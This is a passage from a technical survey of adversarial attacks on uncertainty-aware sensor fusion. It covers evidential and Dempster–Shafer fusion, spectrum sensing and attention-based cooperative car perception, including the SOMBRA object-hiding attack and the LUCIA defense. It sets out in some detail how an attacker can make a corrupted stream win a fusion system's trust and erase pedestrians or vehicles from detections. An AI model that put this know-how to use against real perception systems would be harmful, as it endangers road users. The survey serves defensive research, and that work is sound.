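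These averages don't show how often the network is wrong and certain at once, because a model can be underconfident on average and still be very confident in some mistakes. Like the stabilizing attack of 2023, this attack reinforces whatever answer the network already gives, so it avoids the difficulty of changing one. On CIFAR-10, at least 80 percent of those answers were right.

Tests on unfamiliar images come closer to showing a classifier wrong and certain at once, because every confident answer there is a mistake. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images of other objects and measured how often an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Chance would give 50 percent. Without an attack, six robust models scored between 82 and 84 percent. Changing the unfamiliar images by 8 levels lowered five of the models to between 64 and 68 percent and the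 sixth to 35 percent, so the sixth was usually more certain about unfamiliar objects than familiar ones. That model had one of the highest accuracies on clean images, 93.7 percent, and was 63.9 percent accurate under ordinary attacks, which shows that a model with robust answers doesn't necessarily have robust uncertainty.

One model, built on differential equations, appeared almost immune to the attack, but Ledda and colleagues mark its results as unreliable. Such models can hide the gradients that an attack follows without being harder to fool by other means. The study also measured uncertainty only by entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes, and not by scores based on repeated runs, like those in Lou and colleagues' system.

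Earlier and simpler versions of adversarial training were less consistent. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi added 10,000 altered images, made with several networks, to the training data. On CIFAR-10, an attacker then had to alter images 27 percent more to cause a bare error and 40 percent more to give the wrong class a lead of 20. On digits, the required alterations shrank by 7 and 23 percent.

A fusion system that favors confident streams can give too little weight to an accurate but underconfident model. One of the robust CIFAR-10 models was right on 92 percent of clean images, but its average confidence was only about 60 percent. If a manufacturer trained the camera network this way and left the LiDAR network unprotected, the system would shift weight from the camera to the LiDAR even without an attack. An attacker who corrupted the LiDAR could then outweigh the camera with a less confident false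 output than before the robust training. Rescaling the camera's scores to match its accuracy on clean images would restore its weight, but it would also raise the confidence of any errors an attacker could still cause.

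## Experiments on evidential and Dempster–Shafer fusion

In Han and colleagues' fusion model, each stream has its own evidential network, and under Dempster's rule a stream with enough evidence for the wrong class makes the fused prediction wrong. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether an attack on the input can produce that much evidence, and the earliest tests used single networks.

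### Certainty after an ordinary attack

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier et al., 2020) attacked four models that output evidence, or similar counts, for each class. It used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an input in small steps that each increase the model's error, and pulls the input back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. The attack targeted only the predicted class, not the uncertainty estimate.

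EvNet, one of the models, is an evidential network like those in Han and colleagues' streams. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10. The radius is an ℓ₂ distance, and a radius of 0.2 is equivalent to changing every value in the image by about one brightness level.

| Radius | Accuracy (%) | Certainty score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 97.9 | – |
| 0.1 | 71.7 | 85.9 | 48.4 |
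| 0.2 | 48.8 | 57.2 | 46.9 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 46.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 46.3 |

The certainty score measures how well certainty separates right answers from wrong ones. To calculate it, rank all answers from most to least certain, go down the list, and at each right answer note what share of the answers so far are right. The average of these shares is the score, known as the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 100 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and roughly equals the accuracy if certainty carries no information. (The paper labels wrong answers as the class to find, but the scores could not fall toward zero along with accuracy if that were so.)

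Most of the drop from 97.9 to 10.2 therefore comes from the network giving fewer right answers. At a radius of 0.2, a random ranking would have scored about 49, so certainty still carried a little information, but at 0.5 it carried none. PriorNet, a model that also trains on unfamiliar images, had the highest accuracy at that radius, 54.0 percent, but its certainty score was only 37.6 because its wrong answers tended to be more certain than its right ones.

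The detection score uses the same calculation to test whether attacked images look less certain than clean ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives a score of about 50. The score falls to about 31 in the worst case, when every attacked image looks more certain than every clean one. EvNet stayed just below 50, so its attacked images looked about as certain as the clean ones or slightly more certain. At a radius of 4, two of the other models scored 31.2 and 31.4, close to the worst case. Ordinary adversarial training made the models' answers more robust but did not improve detection.

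The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. On handwritten digits attacked at a radius of 1, EvNet's detection score was 75.9 with differential entropy but 42.7 with total evidence alone. Differential entropy depends on how the evidence is divided among the classes as well as on its amount. Dempster's rule takes its uncertainty from total evidence, so it would have given the attacked digits at least as much influence as clean ones, even though differential entropy from the same network could help detect the attack.

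One model did detect large changes. PostNet, which estimates how common an input is in the training data, reached a detection score of 99.0 on motor-current measurements at a radius of 4. But an attacker would choose a smaller change, because a radius of 0.1 was enough to reduce PostNet's accuracy from 98.3 to 13.1 percent, with a detection score of 47.7.

### Attacks aimed at the evidence

Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked uncertainty directly, using differential entropy as the loss. In one test they altered photographs of house numbers, which a CIFAR-10 model should not recognize, to make them look familiar. Before the attack, EvNet gave a house number a higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 image 88 percent of the time. This fell to 72 percent at a radius of 0.1 and 48 percent at 0.5, slightly worse than guessing. The attack easily creates false certainty, but it doesn't let the attacker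 choose the class.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) builds an attack on the evidence into training. For each image, the attack looks for the change that most alters the logarithms of the class counts (evidence plus 1), and training then penalizes the difference between the clean and attacked counts. Limiting the change in the logarithms limits how much both belief and certainty can change, because if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, no count or sum of counts can change by more than a factor of e^ρ.

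Such a limit would be valuable for fusion. Suppose a LiDAR network has evidence of 8 for a pedestrian and none for an empty road. To outweigh a clean camera with evidence of 8 for a pedestrian, the attacker must raise the LiDAR's count for an empty road from 1 to more than 9, so ρ must exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. If the network provably kept ρ below 2.2, the attack could not overturn the camera's answer. However, the training method only discourages large changes and doesn't guarantee any limit on ρ.

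On CIFAR-10 the method averaged 71.5 percent accuracy over clean and attacked images, slightly better than the strongest earlier methods, and its uncertainty estimates were also better at picking out its errors. Without the penalty on changes in evidence, average accuracy was 20.1 percent, so accuracy on clean images can't have exceeded 40.2 percent. Training had evidently gone wrong before any attack, so the result doesn't show that plain evidential networks are fragile.

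Aiming the training attacks at the evidence made little difference. When Sournac and colleagues trained with ordinary attacks on the predicted class instead, accuracy changed by only a quarter of a percentage point and the ranking of errors improved slightly. Their final tests also used ordinary attacks, so they don't show how the trained network would respond to an attacker who raises evidence for one chosen wrong class.

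### One attacked view among several

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, tested fusion models by attacking one randomly chosen view of each example with ten steps of PGD. They changed no value by more than 8/255 and left the other views clean. One of the models was TMC, Han and colleagues' basic model, which uses Dempster's rule. Another was ECML, a later model designed for conflicting views, which averages the views' evidence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

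| Dataset | Views | Classes | TMC, clean | TMC, attacked | ECML, clean | ECML, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE (faces) | 3 | 68 | 91.85 | 17.79 | 93.68 | 41.62 |
| Scene (places) | 3 | 15 | 67.71 | 18.19 | 73.20 | 6.67 |
| Leaves | 3 | 100 | 86.81 | 21.00 | 94.63 | 54.40 |
| Fashion (clothes) | 3 | 10 | 95.40 | 31.28 | 95.24 | 18.28 |
| NUS-WIDE (photographs) | 5 | 12 | 35.67 | 15.42 | 41.21 | 16.83 |
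| MSRC (photographs) | 5 | 7 | 92.38 | 72.38 | 92.38 | 80.00 |

On PIE, corrupting one of the three views was usually enough to change TMC's final answer. On Scene, ECML did no better than guessing.

Under attack, ECML's reported uncertainty on PIE also fell well below its level on clean data. Because ECML averages evidence and the other views had not changed, its uncertainty could fall only if the attacked view's total evidence rose. An ordinary attack therefore made the corrupted view both wrong and more influential. This agrees with the single-network results. It also shows that replacing Dempster's rule with an average doesn't solve the problem when the average is over evidence, which, unlike a probability, has no upper limit.

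The experiment differs importantly from an attack on a car because the three views of a face in PIE, its brightness values and two sets of texture measurements, are all computed from the same photograph. Altering the photograph would change all three, but Wang and colleagues altered one list of measurements directly. This is a reasonable stand-in for corrupting one sensor, but it gives little indication of how hard it would be to corrupt a real one.

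In these tests, it mostly helped to have the pseudo-view, the joint stream in Han and colleagues' enhanced model, even though it gives a corrupted stream a second route to the output. Under attack, the enhanced model scored 40 percent on PIE, compared with 18 for TMC, and 75 percent on Fashion, compared with 31. It did worse only on Scene, at 14 percent compared with 18. The pseudo-view likely helps because most of its input stays clean when the attacker changes only one of the original views.

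### Whether more clean views protect the output

Dempster's rule should make a larger majority of clean streams very hard to outweigh. With three classes and evidence of 8 per stream, two clean streams that agree have a combined evidence of 37, and four have 539. The five-view datasets should therefore resist corruption much better than the three-view ones.

Of the two five-view datasets, only MSRC shows a clear advantage over the three-view datasets. TMC kept 78 percent of its accuracy on MSRC and 43 percent on NUS-WIDE, compared with 19 to 33 percent on the three-view datasets. But these figures partly reflect the number of classes, because guessing is right more often when there are fewer of them. If only accuracy above the level of guessing is counted, TMC kept 74 percent on MSRC and 26 percent on NUS-WIDE, compared with 18 to 25 percent on the three-view datasets. The MSRC test set contains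 just 42 images, and TMC's accuracy on it varied between runs with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

The poor result on NUS-WIDE makes sense if clean views protect the output only when they agree. TMC correctly classified barely a third of clean NUS-WIDE photographs, so the four clean views often had little evidence for the right class or supported different classes. On MSRC, clean accuracy was 92 percent. For a car, this suggests that a third or fourth sensor helps most in conditions where each sensor can detect the hazard, and much less in fog or at long range. A proper test would remove views from one dataset one at a time and keep everything else the same.

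### Defenses and the attacks they faced

Wang and colleagues' own defense, RDML, starts by training an evidential network on a mixture of clean and attacked data. It then freezes that network and uses its evidence to judge which parts of each view to trust:

- The evidence determines a mask, which gives every feature in the view a value between 0 and 1.
- Multiplying the view by the mask yields a part that RDML treats as clean. The rest goes through a second network that tries to repair it.
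- RDML adds the two parts together and uses the frozen network's evidence again to give less weight to features that still look unreliable.
- Dempster's rule combines the views as before.

RDML scored 88.97 percent on PIE with one attacked view, compared with 97.79 percent on clean data. The next-best method scored 73.68 percent. RDML's uncertainty estimates also behaved as they should on MSRC, staying close to the clean level when the attack changed only a few views and rising when it changed more.

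Some of the comparisons are weak. The enhanced TMC model had an accuracy of 1.47 percent on PIE after adversarial training, exactly what random guessing among 68 people would give, so the training must have failed. On Fashion, where adversarial training of ECML worked, RDML beat the adversarially trained ECML by only half a percentage point.

A more serious doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit on the attack's changes from 8/255 (0.031) to 0.1, RDML's accuracy on PIE rose from 88.97 to 94.26 percent, which they present as a sign of robustness. But the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so a good attack on a fixed model can't do worse under it. Either they retrained the model at each limit, or the attack missed effective changes that were available to it.

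PGD may fail because of the mask. The mask includes random noise, and its settings push most values close to 0 or 1, where a small change to the input barely moves them and leaves PGD little gradient to use. Carlini and Wagner evaded a randomized detector by optimizing against several fixed versions of the network at once, and the same approach might work here. Wang and colleagues report no attack designed around the mask, so 88.97 percent is best read as RDML's accuracy against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it.

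Another approach is to measure disagreement. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure in *Evidential dissonance measure in robust multi-view classification to resist adversarial attack*, after finding that evidential fusion is vulnerable to adversarial examples. According to Wang and colleagues, Yue's group attributes this vulnerability to the difficulty of judging the quality of an attacked view.

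In the theory of subjective opinions, which supplies the terms used in evidential models, dissonance usually means uncertainty caused by strong support for competing classes. When only two classes have any support, dissonance equals twice the smaller of the two beliefs. Two streams with evidence of 8 for different classes produce a fused dissonance of 0.84. In the earlier example, where a corrupted LiDAR has evidence of 97 against the camera's 8, dissonance is only 0.15 because the fused belief in a pedestrian is small. This version of the measure therefore works best against a moderately confident attacker, a weakness that comparing the streams before fusion avoids.

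In *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare noisy views with accidentally mismatched ones, such as a depth image of a bedroom paired with a color image of a bathroom. They observe that noisy views usually have high uncertainty, but mismatched views often give a wrong answer with low uncertainty, and Dempster's rule then puts too much weight on the dominant evidence. A successful attack likewise produces a wrong answer with low uncertainty, but does so deliberately.

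The method lowers a view's weight if it is uncertain or disagrees with the others. A view's conflict score is its average distance from the other views, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their class scores. When there are only two views, both always get the same score. With three views, of which two agree completely and one supports a different class, the odd one scores 1 and the others 0.5. With five views, of which four agree, the scores are 1 and 0.25. Adding clean views therefore helps to identify the corrupted one as well as to outweigh it. The method outperformed 15 others across eight datasets, but the tests covered accidental conflicts, not an attacker who could keep the conflict score low by moving the answer only as far as necessary.

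Even without an attack, uncertainty may not be comparable between views. *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild* (Liu, 2025) reports that the size of a view's uncertainty depends heavily on how its data are distributed and how far training has progressed. If one sensor's network consistently outputs more evidence than the others, that sensor would be a good first target for an attacker.

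### The missing budget figure

None of these experiments measures how much larger a perturbation must be to make a corrupted view look trustworthy as well as change the answer. Wang and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget at 8/255 and reported accuracy, but they did not attack each view's network on its own for comparison. As in other fixed-budget tests, changing the answer may have taken less than the full budget, and the rest could have been used to raise the evidence further. No study both used a loss that explicitly raises one view's evidence for a chosen wrong class and reported how much larger the perturbation had to be.

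The closest figures come from attacks of different sizes on TMNR, an evidential fusion model designed for mislabeled training data. On PIE, it lost 16 percentage points of accuracy when the attack's changes were limited to 0.031 and 31 points when they were limited to 0.1. Roughly doubling the loss thus took a limit about three times as large. But these figures measure damage to the fused output and don't separate the change needed to fool one view from the change needed to outweigh the rest.

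The linear estimate gives an idea of what a proper measurement might find. Suppose a LiDAR network's raw outputs are 8 for a pedestrian and 0 for an empty road, and each unit of budget lowers the first and raises the second by g. The LiDAR's own answer flips at a budget of 4/g. With ReLU outputs, three classes and clean streams that each have evidence of 8 for a pedestrian, the budgets for changing the fused answer are:

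| Clean streams | Evidence to outweigh | Budget | Extra cost of trust | Extra cost if probabilities multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8/g | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 37.3 | 37.3/g | 9.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 145 | 145/g | 36 | 4 |

The last column comes from the earlier estimate for ordinary classifiers with equal margins. Evidential fusion could be much harder to attack, because the attacker has to produce evidence in proportion to a total that multiplies with each clean stream. An ordinary classifier's odds grow just as fast, but the attacker can match them by raising the raw score by a fixed amount for each clean stream.

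This advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows, because the bonus for agreement shrinks too. With the 68 classes of PIE, two clean streams have a combined evidence of 17, and the extra amount the attacker needs is 4.2 instead of 9.3. The advantage would also shrink if the network used an exponential to produce its evidence, or if its outputs rose more steeply once the answer had flipped. TMC's collapse on PIE shows that a perturbation of 8/255 was usually enough to overcome whatever protection the two clean views gave, but it doesn't show by how much.

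### Nodes that report false certainty

All the attacks so far change the input to a neural network, which limits how much evidence a given change can produce. When separate devices share their conclusions, an attacker who controls one device can bypass the network and report any level of certainty.

Researchers have studied this problem in cognitive radio, where unlicensed devices use a frequency while its licensed user is silent. Each device listens for the licensed signal, and the devices pool their reports because an obstacle may block the signal for some of them. In *A Robust Secure Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Scheme Based on Evidence Theory*, Nguyen-Thanh and Koo (2009) used Dempster–Shafer fusion to pool the reports and considered malicious devices that falsify theirs.

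Under Dempster's rule, one dishonest device can outweigh many honest ones. If nine honest devices each assign 0.5 to "idle" and leave 0.5 unassigned, their combined belief that the frequency is idle is 0.998. If a tenth device then assigns 0.999 to "busy", the fused belief in "busy" is 0.66. If it assigns 1, the fused belief in "busy" is 1, however many honest devices disagree.

Once the attacker has taken control of a device or joined the network with one, reporting 0.999 takes no more effort than reporting 0.51. Wherever one liar is enough, making the false result look trustworthy therefore takes no extra effort (a ratio of 1). Attacks on images are limited by a perturbation budget, but these reports have no such limit unless the receiver imposes one, as it does by discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 for every device, the fused belief in "idle" in this example is 0.96 even if the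 liar claims complete certainty.

In *Securing Collaborative Spectrum Sensing against Untrustworthy Secondary Users in Cognitive Radio Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2009) studied a network of ten devices that had to detect 99 percent of licensed transmissions. One malicious device raised the rate of false alarms, which leave idle frequencies unused, to 72 percent, and two raised it to 85 percent. Excluding devices with suspicious reports cut these rates to 5 and 8 percent. A single malicious device probably did so much harm because a network that must hardly ever miss a transmission has to take isolated reports seriously. A car that must hardly ever miss a pedestrian has the same difficulty with phantom obstacles.

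Nguyen-Thanh and Koo's defense estimates the fusion parameters with robust statistics, which a few extreme values can't shift far, and adds a reliability weight for each device. In their simulations, it was highly effective at eliminating malicious devices. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2014), in *A robust cooperative spectrum sensing scheme based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, similarly calculate a degree of trustworthiness for each device. These weights come from comparisons over many reports rather than from the certainty a device reports, so they are closer to Shafer's idea of a witness with a known record. They are vulnerable to an attacker who behaves honestly until lying becomes useful. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) therefore treats the problem as a game between the attacker and the designer of the fusion rule, and looks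 for an equilibrium between their strategies.

Defense is harder without a central receiver. *Credible fusion of evidence in distributed system subject to cyberattacks* (Ma and Liang, 2024) considers drones that exchange evidence only with their neighbors. Some drones may stop responding, and others may send false messages. Each drone broadcasts its current state, its neighbors compare these broadcasts to identify attackers, and the system then excludes the attackers' evidence.

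For the remaining drones, Ma and Liang average the evidence before applying Dempster's rule. Each drone's weight in the average depends on how well its evidence fits the hypotheses that the group's combined evidence currently favors, and the weights are recalculated as that combined evidence changes. The system then combines the average with itself, roughly once for each drone. Averaging first removes a single source's power to veto a hypothesis. In the radio example, even if the liar assigns 1 to "busy" and all ten devices have equal weight, combining ten copies of the average gives a belief of 0.99 in "idle", whereas Dempster's rule alone made "busy" certain.

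The scheme relies on strong assumptions. A deceptive drone must send the same false message to all its neighbors and keep attacking throughout the fusion process, and attackers can make up only a limited fraction of any honest drone's neighbors. Comparing states is better suited to catching a drone that tampers with the shared calculation than one that follows every step correctly but starts from a corrupted sensor reading. Against the second kind, the group has to rely on the weights, which favor whichever hypothesis most of the evidence already supports.

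## Experiments on learned attention and gating

Radios and drones that exchange belief masses send their certainty explicitly. In most current designs for cooperating cars, each car instead sends a feature map with no certainty score, usually a bird's-eye-view grid computed from its LiDAR data. The receiving car's fusion network weights this map mainly by comparing it with the car's own map. An attacker who controls a sending car can't simply report high certainty, but can alter the map so that the comparison gives it more weight.

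### How attention divides the weight

Most of these fusion networks use dot-product attention. At each location on the map, every car's features form a vector of C numbers. The network multiplies the receiving car's vector with car j's vector, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √C. This gives a raw score Sⱼ, which is high when the two vectors are large and point in similar directions. The network then turns the scores into shares:

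share of car j = exp(Sⱼ) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … + exp(S_N))

N is the number of cars, including the receiving one. The fused vector is the sum of all the vectors, each multiplied by its share. Because the shares add up to 1, any increase in the attacker's share reduces the combined share of the clean cars.

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, derive a bound on that gain. If the attacker raises its own raw score by D, then

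attacker's share ≤ e^D / (e^D + N − 1)

| Gain in raw score (D) | Largest share among 5 cars | Largest share among 50 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Clean streams give less protection here than under a fixed rule. To get half the attention, the attacker needs a gain of ln(N − 1), which is 1.4 among 5 cars and 3.9 among 50. With ten times as many cars, the attacker therefore needs only 2.8 times the gain, but would need ten times the perturbation against a system that multiplies the probabilities of equally confident streams. However, half the attention may not be enough to change the fused output.

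The gain grows in proportion to the perturbation. If the attacker may change each number by at most ε, the attacker does best by moving every entry by ε in the direction of the sign of the receiving car's entry. This raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values in the receiving car's vector, divided by √C. If C = 384 and the receiving car's entries average 1 in absolute value, changing each number by 0.2 raises the score by 3.9. The gain is large because many small changes add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model.

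The bound is approximate because it assumes that all cars start with about the same score. If the attacker's score starts 1 higher than the others, a gain of 4 among 50 cars gives the attacker a share of 0.75 instead of 0.53. But the receiving car's vector usually matches itself well, which raises the car's share of its own attention and lowers the attacker's.

### Capturing attention inside one network

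The idea of attacking attention directly came from image recognition. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses the same formula to set how much each patch contributes to the others. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) replaced one small square of an image and tried to make the network attend to that square more than to any other part.

Lovisotto and colleagues first explain why ordinary attacks make little use of attention. These attacks follow the gradient, which predicts the effect of a small change. If a patch has a share α of the attention, raising its raw score by one unit should add about α(1 − α) to that share. With 200 patches that each have a share of 0.005, raising one patch's score by 6 would add only 0.03 to its share based on the gradient, but the share would actually rise to 0.67. In the networks they examined, the gradient through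 the attention shares was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the features, so an ordinary attack works mostly on the features.

The Attention-Fool attack adds a term that raises the raw attention scores before the network converts them to shares of attention. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one standard transformer was 85.0 percent accurate without an attack. An ordinary attack with a patch covering 0.5 percent of the image lowered accuracy to 13.5 percent, and adding the attention term lowered it to 2.6 percent. Part of that further drop reflects the ordinary attack's weak search, because averaging the gradient over successive steps lowered accuracy to 3.1 percent without the attention term. On another transformer, the attention term lowered accuracy only from 36.0 to 33.7 percent.

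The results for object detection are closer to fusion. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch in the corner of 100 street and household photographs and tried to make a detector miss everything. They ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the scores reflect objects elsewhere in the image. One version of the detector fell from an average precision of 54.4 to 31.8 under an ordinary attack, and to 2.1 under a combined attack that added the attention term. A patch optimized only to attract attention did as much damage as the combined attack. On a smaller version of the detector, the attention-only patch was less effective, lowering precision to 29.5, compared with 21.0 for the combined attack.

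They also measured the smallest change that captures attention, using random data in an artificial setting. To count as a capture, the attacker's entry had to receive at least 0.99 of the attention from 95 percent of the other entries. The necessary change shrank as the network's weights and the number of features grew, and as the average feature value moved away from zero. Trained transformers tend to have all three properties. In the first layer of the standard transformer, for example, training raised the largest amplification factor in the comparison from 0.8 to 61.

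### Hiding an object from another car

Wang and colleagues applied this idea to cooperating cars in an attack called SOMBRA, which makes objects disappear from another car's detections. The attacker has a car with valid credentials and knows the fusion network. The attacker receives the victim's feature map from the previous moment, but not the maps that other cars send to the victim. In earlier attacks, the attacker was assumed to have all of those maps too.

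SOMBRA edits the feature map just before transmission, so the attacker changes nothing on the road and needs no laser or painted object. The perturbation budget therefore limits how much the numbers in a message can change. It doesn't measure how hard it would be to create the same features by deceiving a real LiDAR.

The attack minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = removal loss − attacker's average attention share

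The removal loss adds up −(1 − p)² ln p over locations on the map, where p is the network's probability that a location contains no object. A location with p = 0.1 contributes 1.87, while one with p = 0.9 contributes only 0.001, so the search concentrates on places where the victim still detects something. To hide one object, the sum covers only that object's location. To hide everything, it covers the whole map. (The paper writes the total as a sum with two positive weights, but its explanation requires opposite signs, since the attack raises attention and lowers the removal loss.)

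The attention term also helps when the attacker hasn't seen the maps from other cars, because those maps hardly affect the result if the altered map receives most of the weight.

The main tests used OPV2V, a simulated dataset with two to five cars per scene. The table shows how often each attack hid a chosen object that the victim's own LiDAR could detect. Accuracy is the mean average precision over all objects, and it was between 0.91 and 0.93 without an attack.

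| Fusion system | Earlier attack succeeds (%) | SOMBRA succeeds (%) | Accuracy after earlier attack | Accuracy after SOMBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 15.26 | 99.61 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| CoAlign | 1.07 | 99.12 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Where2comm | 2.58 | 78.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| V2VAM | 99.80 | 97.37 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

SOMBRA makes the victim lose an object through fusion even though the victim has direct evidence of it. On AttFusion and CoAlign, the rest of the scene remains almost intact, so the driver or a monitoring program would have little reason to suspect an attack. On Where2comm, SOMBRA also damages most other detections.

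SOMBRA is much better than the earlier attack at hiding objects without creating phantoms, but the gap between their scores depends partly on how success is defined. An attack counts as successful only if the object disappears and the victim reports no more than two phantom objects. The earlier attack badly damaged CoAlign's detections, reducing accuracy to 0.05, but it tends to create phantoms and so scores only 1.07 percent. The tests that try to hide every object have a similar problem, because they measure removal by the number of boxes the victim reports, whether or not the boxes match real objects. By this measure, the earlier attack removed 0.15 percent of objects on AttFusion, less than the 3.47 percent that the system missed without any attack.

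### What the attention term adds

Wang and colleagues report that SOMBRA needs less than a hundredth of the earlier attack's perturbation to achieve similar removal rates. The two attacks also use different removal losses, so attention alone doesn't account for the difference. The earlier loss depends on researcher-supplied boxes around the objects to be hidden, and it gives the search no direction if the victim has not yet detected an object.

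To isolate the attention term, they ran SOMBRA with and without it at a strength of 0.25. Strength is the size of each of ten steps, so a single number in the map could change by up to 2.5. The attention term raised the success rate on all four systems, and the benefit grew with the number of cars. The largest difference was on Where2comm with five cars, where removing the term lowered the share of scenes with no detections from nearly 100 percent to below 80 percent. Even without the term, the attack removed roughly 97 percent or more of the objects, so at this strength the removal loss removes most of the objects and capturing attention removes the last few.

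The attention term could matter more at lower strengths or in larger groups. In a simulated traffic jam with 50 cars, where an equal share of attention would be 0.02, the attacker's average share was close to 0.02 without the term. With it, the share stayed above 0.25 at a strength of 0.01 and above 0.9 at 0.1. According to the bound, these shares correspond to raw score gains of at least 2.8 and 6.1.

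In the same traffic jam, SOMBRA removed 99.28 percent of objects on AttFusion, while the earlier attack removed 56.89 percent and the system missed 39.89 percent without an attack. On Where2comm, SOMBRA removed 71.01 percent, compared with 28.26 percent for the earlier attack and 24.59 percent missed without one. These figures again compare attacks with different removal losses. The comparison lacks a test of SOMBRA without its attention term among 50 cars, scored by objects removed rather than attention gained.

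An attacker can dominate V2VAM's fusion without capturing attention, because V2VAM adds the largest value that any car reports for each feature to the weighted sum. This lets one car's clear view of a hazard survive among many poor views, and V2VAM missed only 1.79 percent of objects in the traffic jam. But a large false value survives in the same way. The earlier attack hid the chosen object in 99.80 percent of scenes with a few cars, so SOMBRA had almost no room to improve on it.

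Where2comm is probably less robust than it looks. Attacks optimized against Where2comm itself removed all of the victim's detections in 55 percent of scenes, while attacks optimized against one of the other three systems and then sent to a car running Where2comm did so in more than 99 percent. An attack with full knowledge of the target should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct search must have missed effective changes. The attention term may have helped so much on Where2comm partly because the search was doing badly without it.

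None of these tests shows how much more an attacker must alter a map to gain the fusion system's trust, because none finds the smallest change that hides an object in the attacker's own map. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) provides part of this comparison by decoding the altered maps separately, before fusion. SOMBRA had removed the chosen object from all of them, but as in other fixed-budget tests, a smaller change might have been enough.

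### Giving weight to agreement

The defense that Wang and colleagues propose, LUCIA, adds a trust score that depends on agreement between cars. It shrinks each feature map by averaging over blocks, puts the maps on a common scale, and adds up each map's distances from all the others. The same exponential formula that divides attention then divides distrust, so the map with the largest total distance gets most of it:

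trust of car i = 1 − exp(distanceᵢ) / (exp(distance₁) + … + exp(distance_N))

The fusion network multiplies each car's raw scores by its trust, converts them to shares, multiplies the shares by trust again, and rescales them.

Suppose two clean maps are 2 apart and a corrupted map is 8 from each of them. The distances from each clean map to the other two maps total 10, and those from the corrupted map total 16. Each clean map gets a trust score of 0.998, and the corrupted map gets 0.005. The attacker can still raise the corrupted map's attention score, but a trust score near zero cancels the gain.

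When the victim could detect the chosen object directly, LUCIA preserved its detection against SOMBRA in 93.95 percent of scenes on AttFusion and 85.86 percent on V2VAM. An older defense, which compares detections from randomly chosen groups of cars, preserved it in 3.66 and 7.11 percent. When the object was outside the victim's own view, LUCIA's rates fell to 52.75 and 37.68 percent. In some of the remaining scenes, LUCIA may have blocked the attack and still lost the object, because ignoring the attacker's car loses any object that only that car could see. LUCIA's overall accuracy on AttFusion was 0.84 in every test, whatever the attack, as one would expect if the system continued without the attacker.

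LUCIA's formula makes distrust add up to 1 across all cars, so it can fully exclude at most one car. With only two cars, both always get a trust of 0.5. Two attackers with equally deviant maps also get at least 0.5 each. The paper reports a trust of zero for the attacker throughout its evaluations, which is possible only in scenes with at least three cars. It leaves groups of attackers to future work.

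The adaptive test of LUCIA gives the attacker the victim's exact current map. The attacker alters a copy in steps of 0.01 to hide objects while staying close to the original. LUCIA still preserved 86.74 percent of the objects the attacker chose to hide on AttFusion and 90.35 percent on Where2comm, but only 55.73 percent on V2VAM. When the attacker tried to hide everything, V2VAM lost 52.25 percent of objects and AttFusion lost 7.23 percent.

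This test is less reassuring than the AttFusion result suggests. Suppose there are three cars, and the attacker's altered copy is 1 away from the victim's map, while an honest third car's map is 5 away from both. The distances to the other two maps add up to 6 for the victim and the attacker but 10 for the honest car, so the honest car looks like the outlier. Its trust is 0.04, while the attacker's is 0.98. With three cars, the attacker is trusted least only if its map is farther from the victim's than the honest car's is. The attacker's average trust on AttFusion was below 0.001, so even these small steps must usually have moved the copy a long way by LUCIA's measure. An attacker who directly limited that distance might have done much better.

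### Attacks that avoid standing out

SOMBRA is designed to raise attention at every location on the map, which also makes it easy to detect. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* found that LUCIA separates SOMBRA's maps from honest ones almost perfectly, with scores between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing. Under LUCIA, the attacker therefore loses the trust that the extra attention was meant to gain. LUCIA was much weaker against attacks that change only the area around the target, because it averages over the map, which hides local changes.

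*Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, trying to make the altered map resemble an unaltered one. The attack divides the map into regions by how confident the victim, the attacker and the fused system are in each. It then hides real objects in some regions, adds false ones in others, and keeps the remaining features close to normal.

Where2comm gives such an attacker an unusually direct way to influence fusion. To save bandwidth, each car sends only the parts of its map that look most useful for detection. The receiving car then multiplies the attention share by a confidence map. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GLST* that this favors malicious features twice, first when the system selects what to send and again during fusion. The confidence map comes from the sender's own features, so it has the same weakness as the self-reported certainty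 in evidential fusion. The receiver also has less to cross-check because each car sends less data.

He et al. find that defenses based on a single measure of agreement degrade badly when there are several attackers, because the attackers' maps can support each other. Their defense compares whole maps, local differences at several scales, and the layout of objects that the victim detects by itself. With four attackers, it kept an average precision of 0.69 under a lenient matching rule. The attackers in this test did not coordinate their changes, so a coordinated group could be harder to stop.

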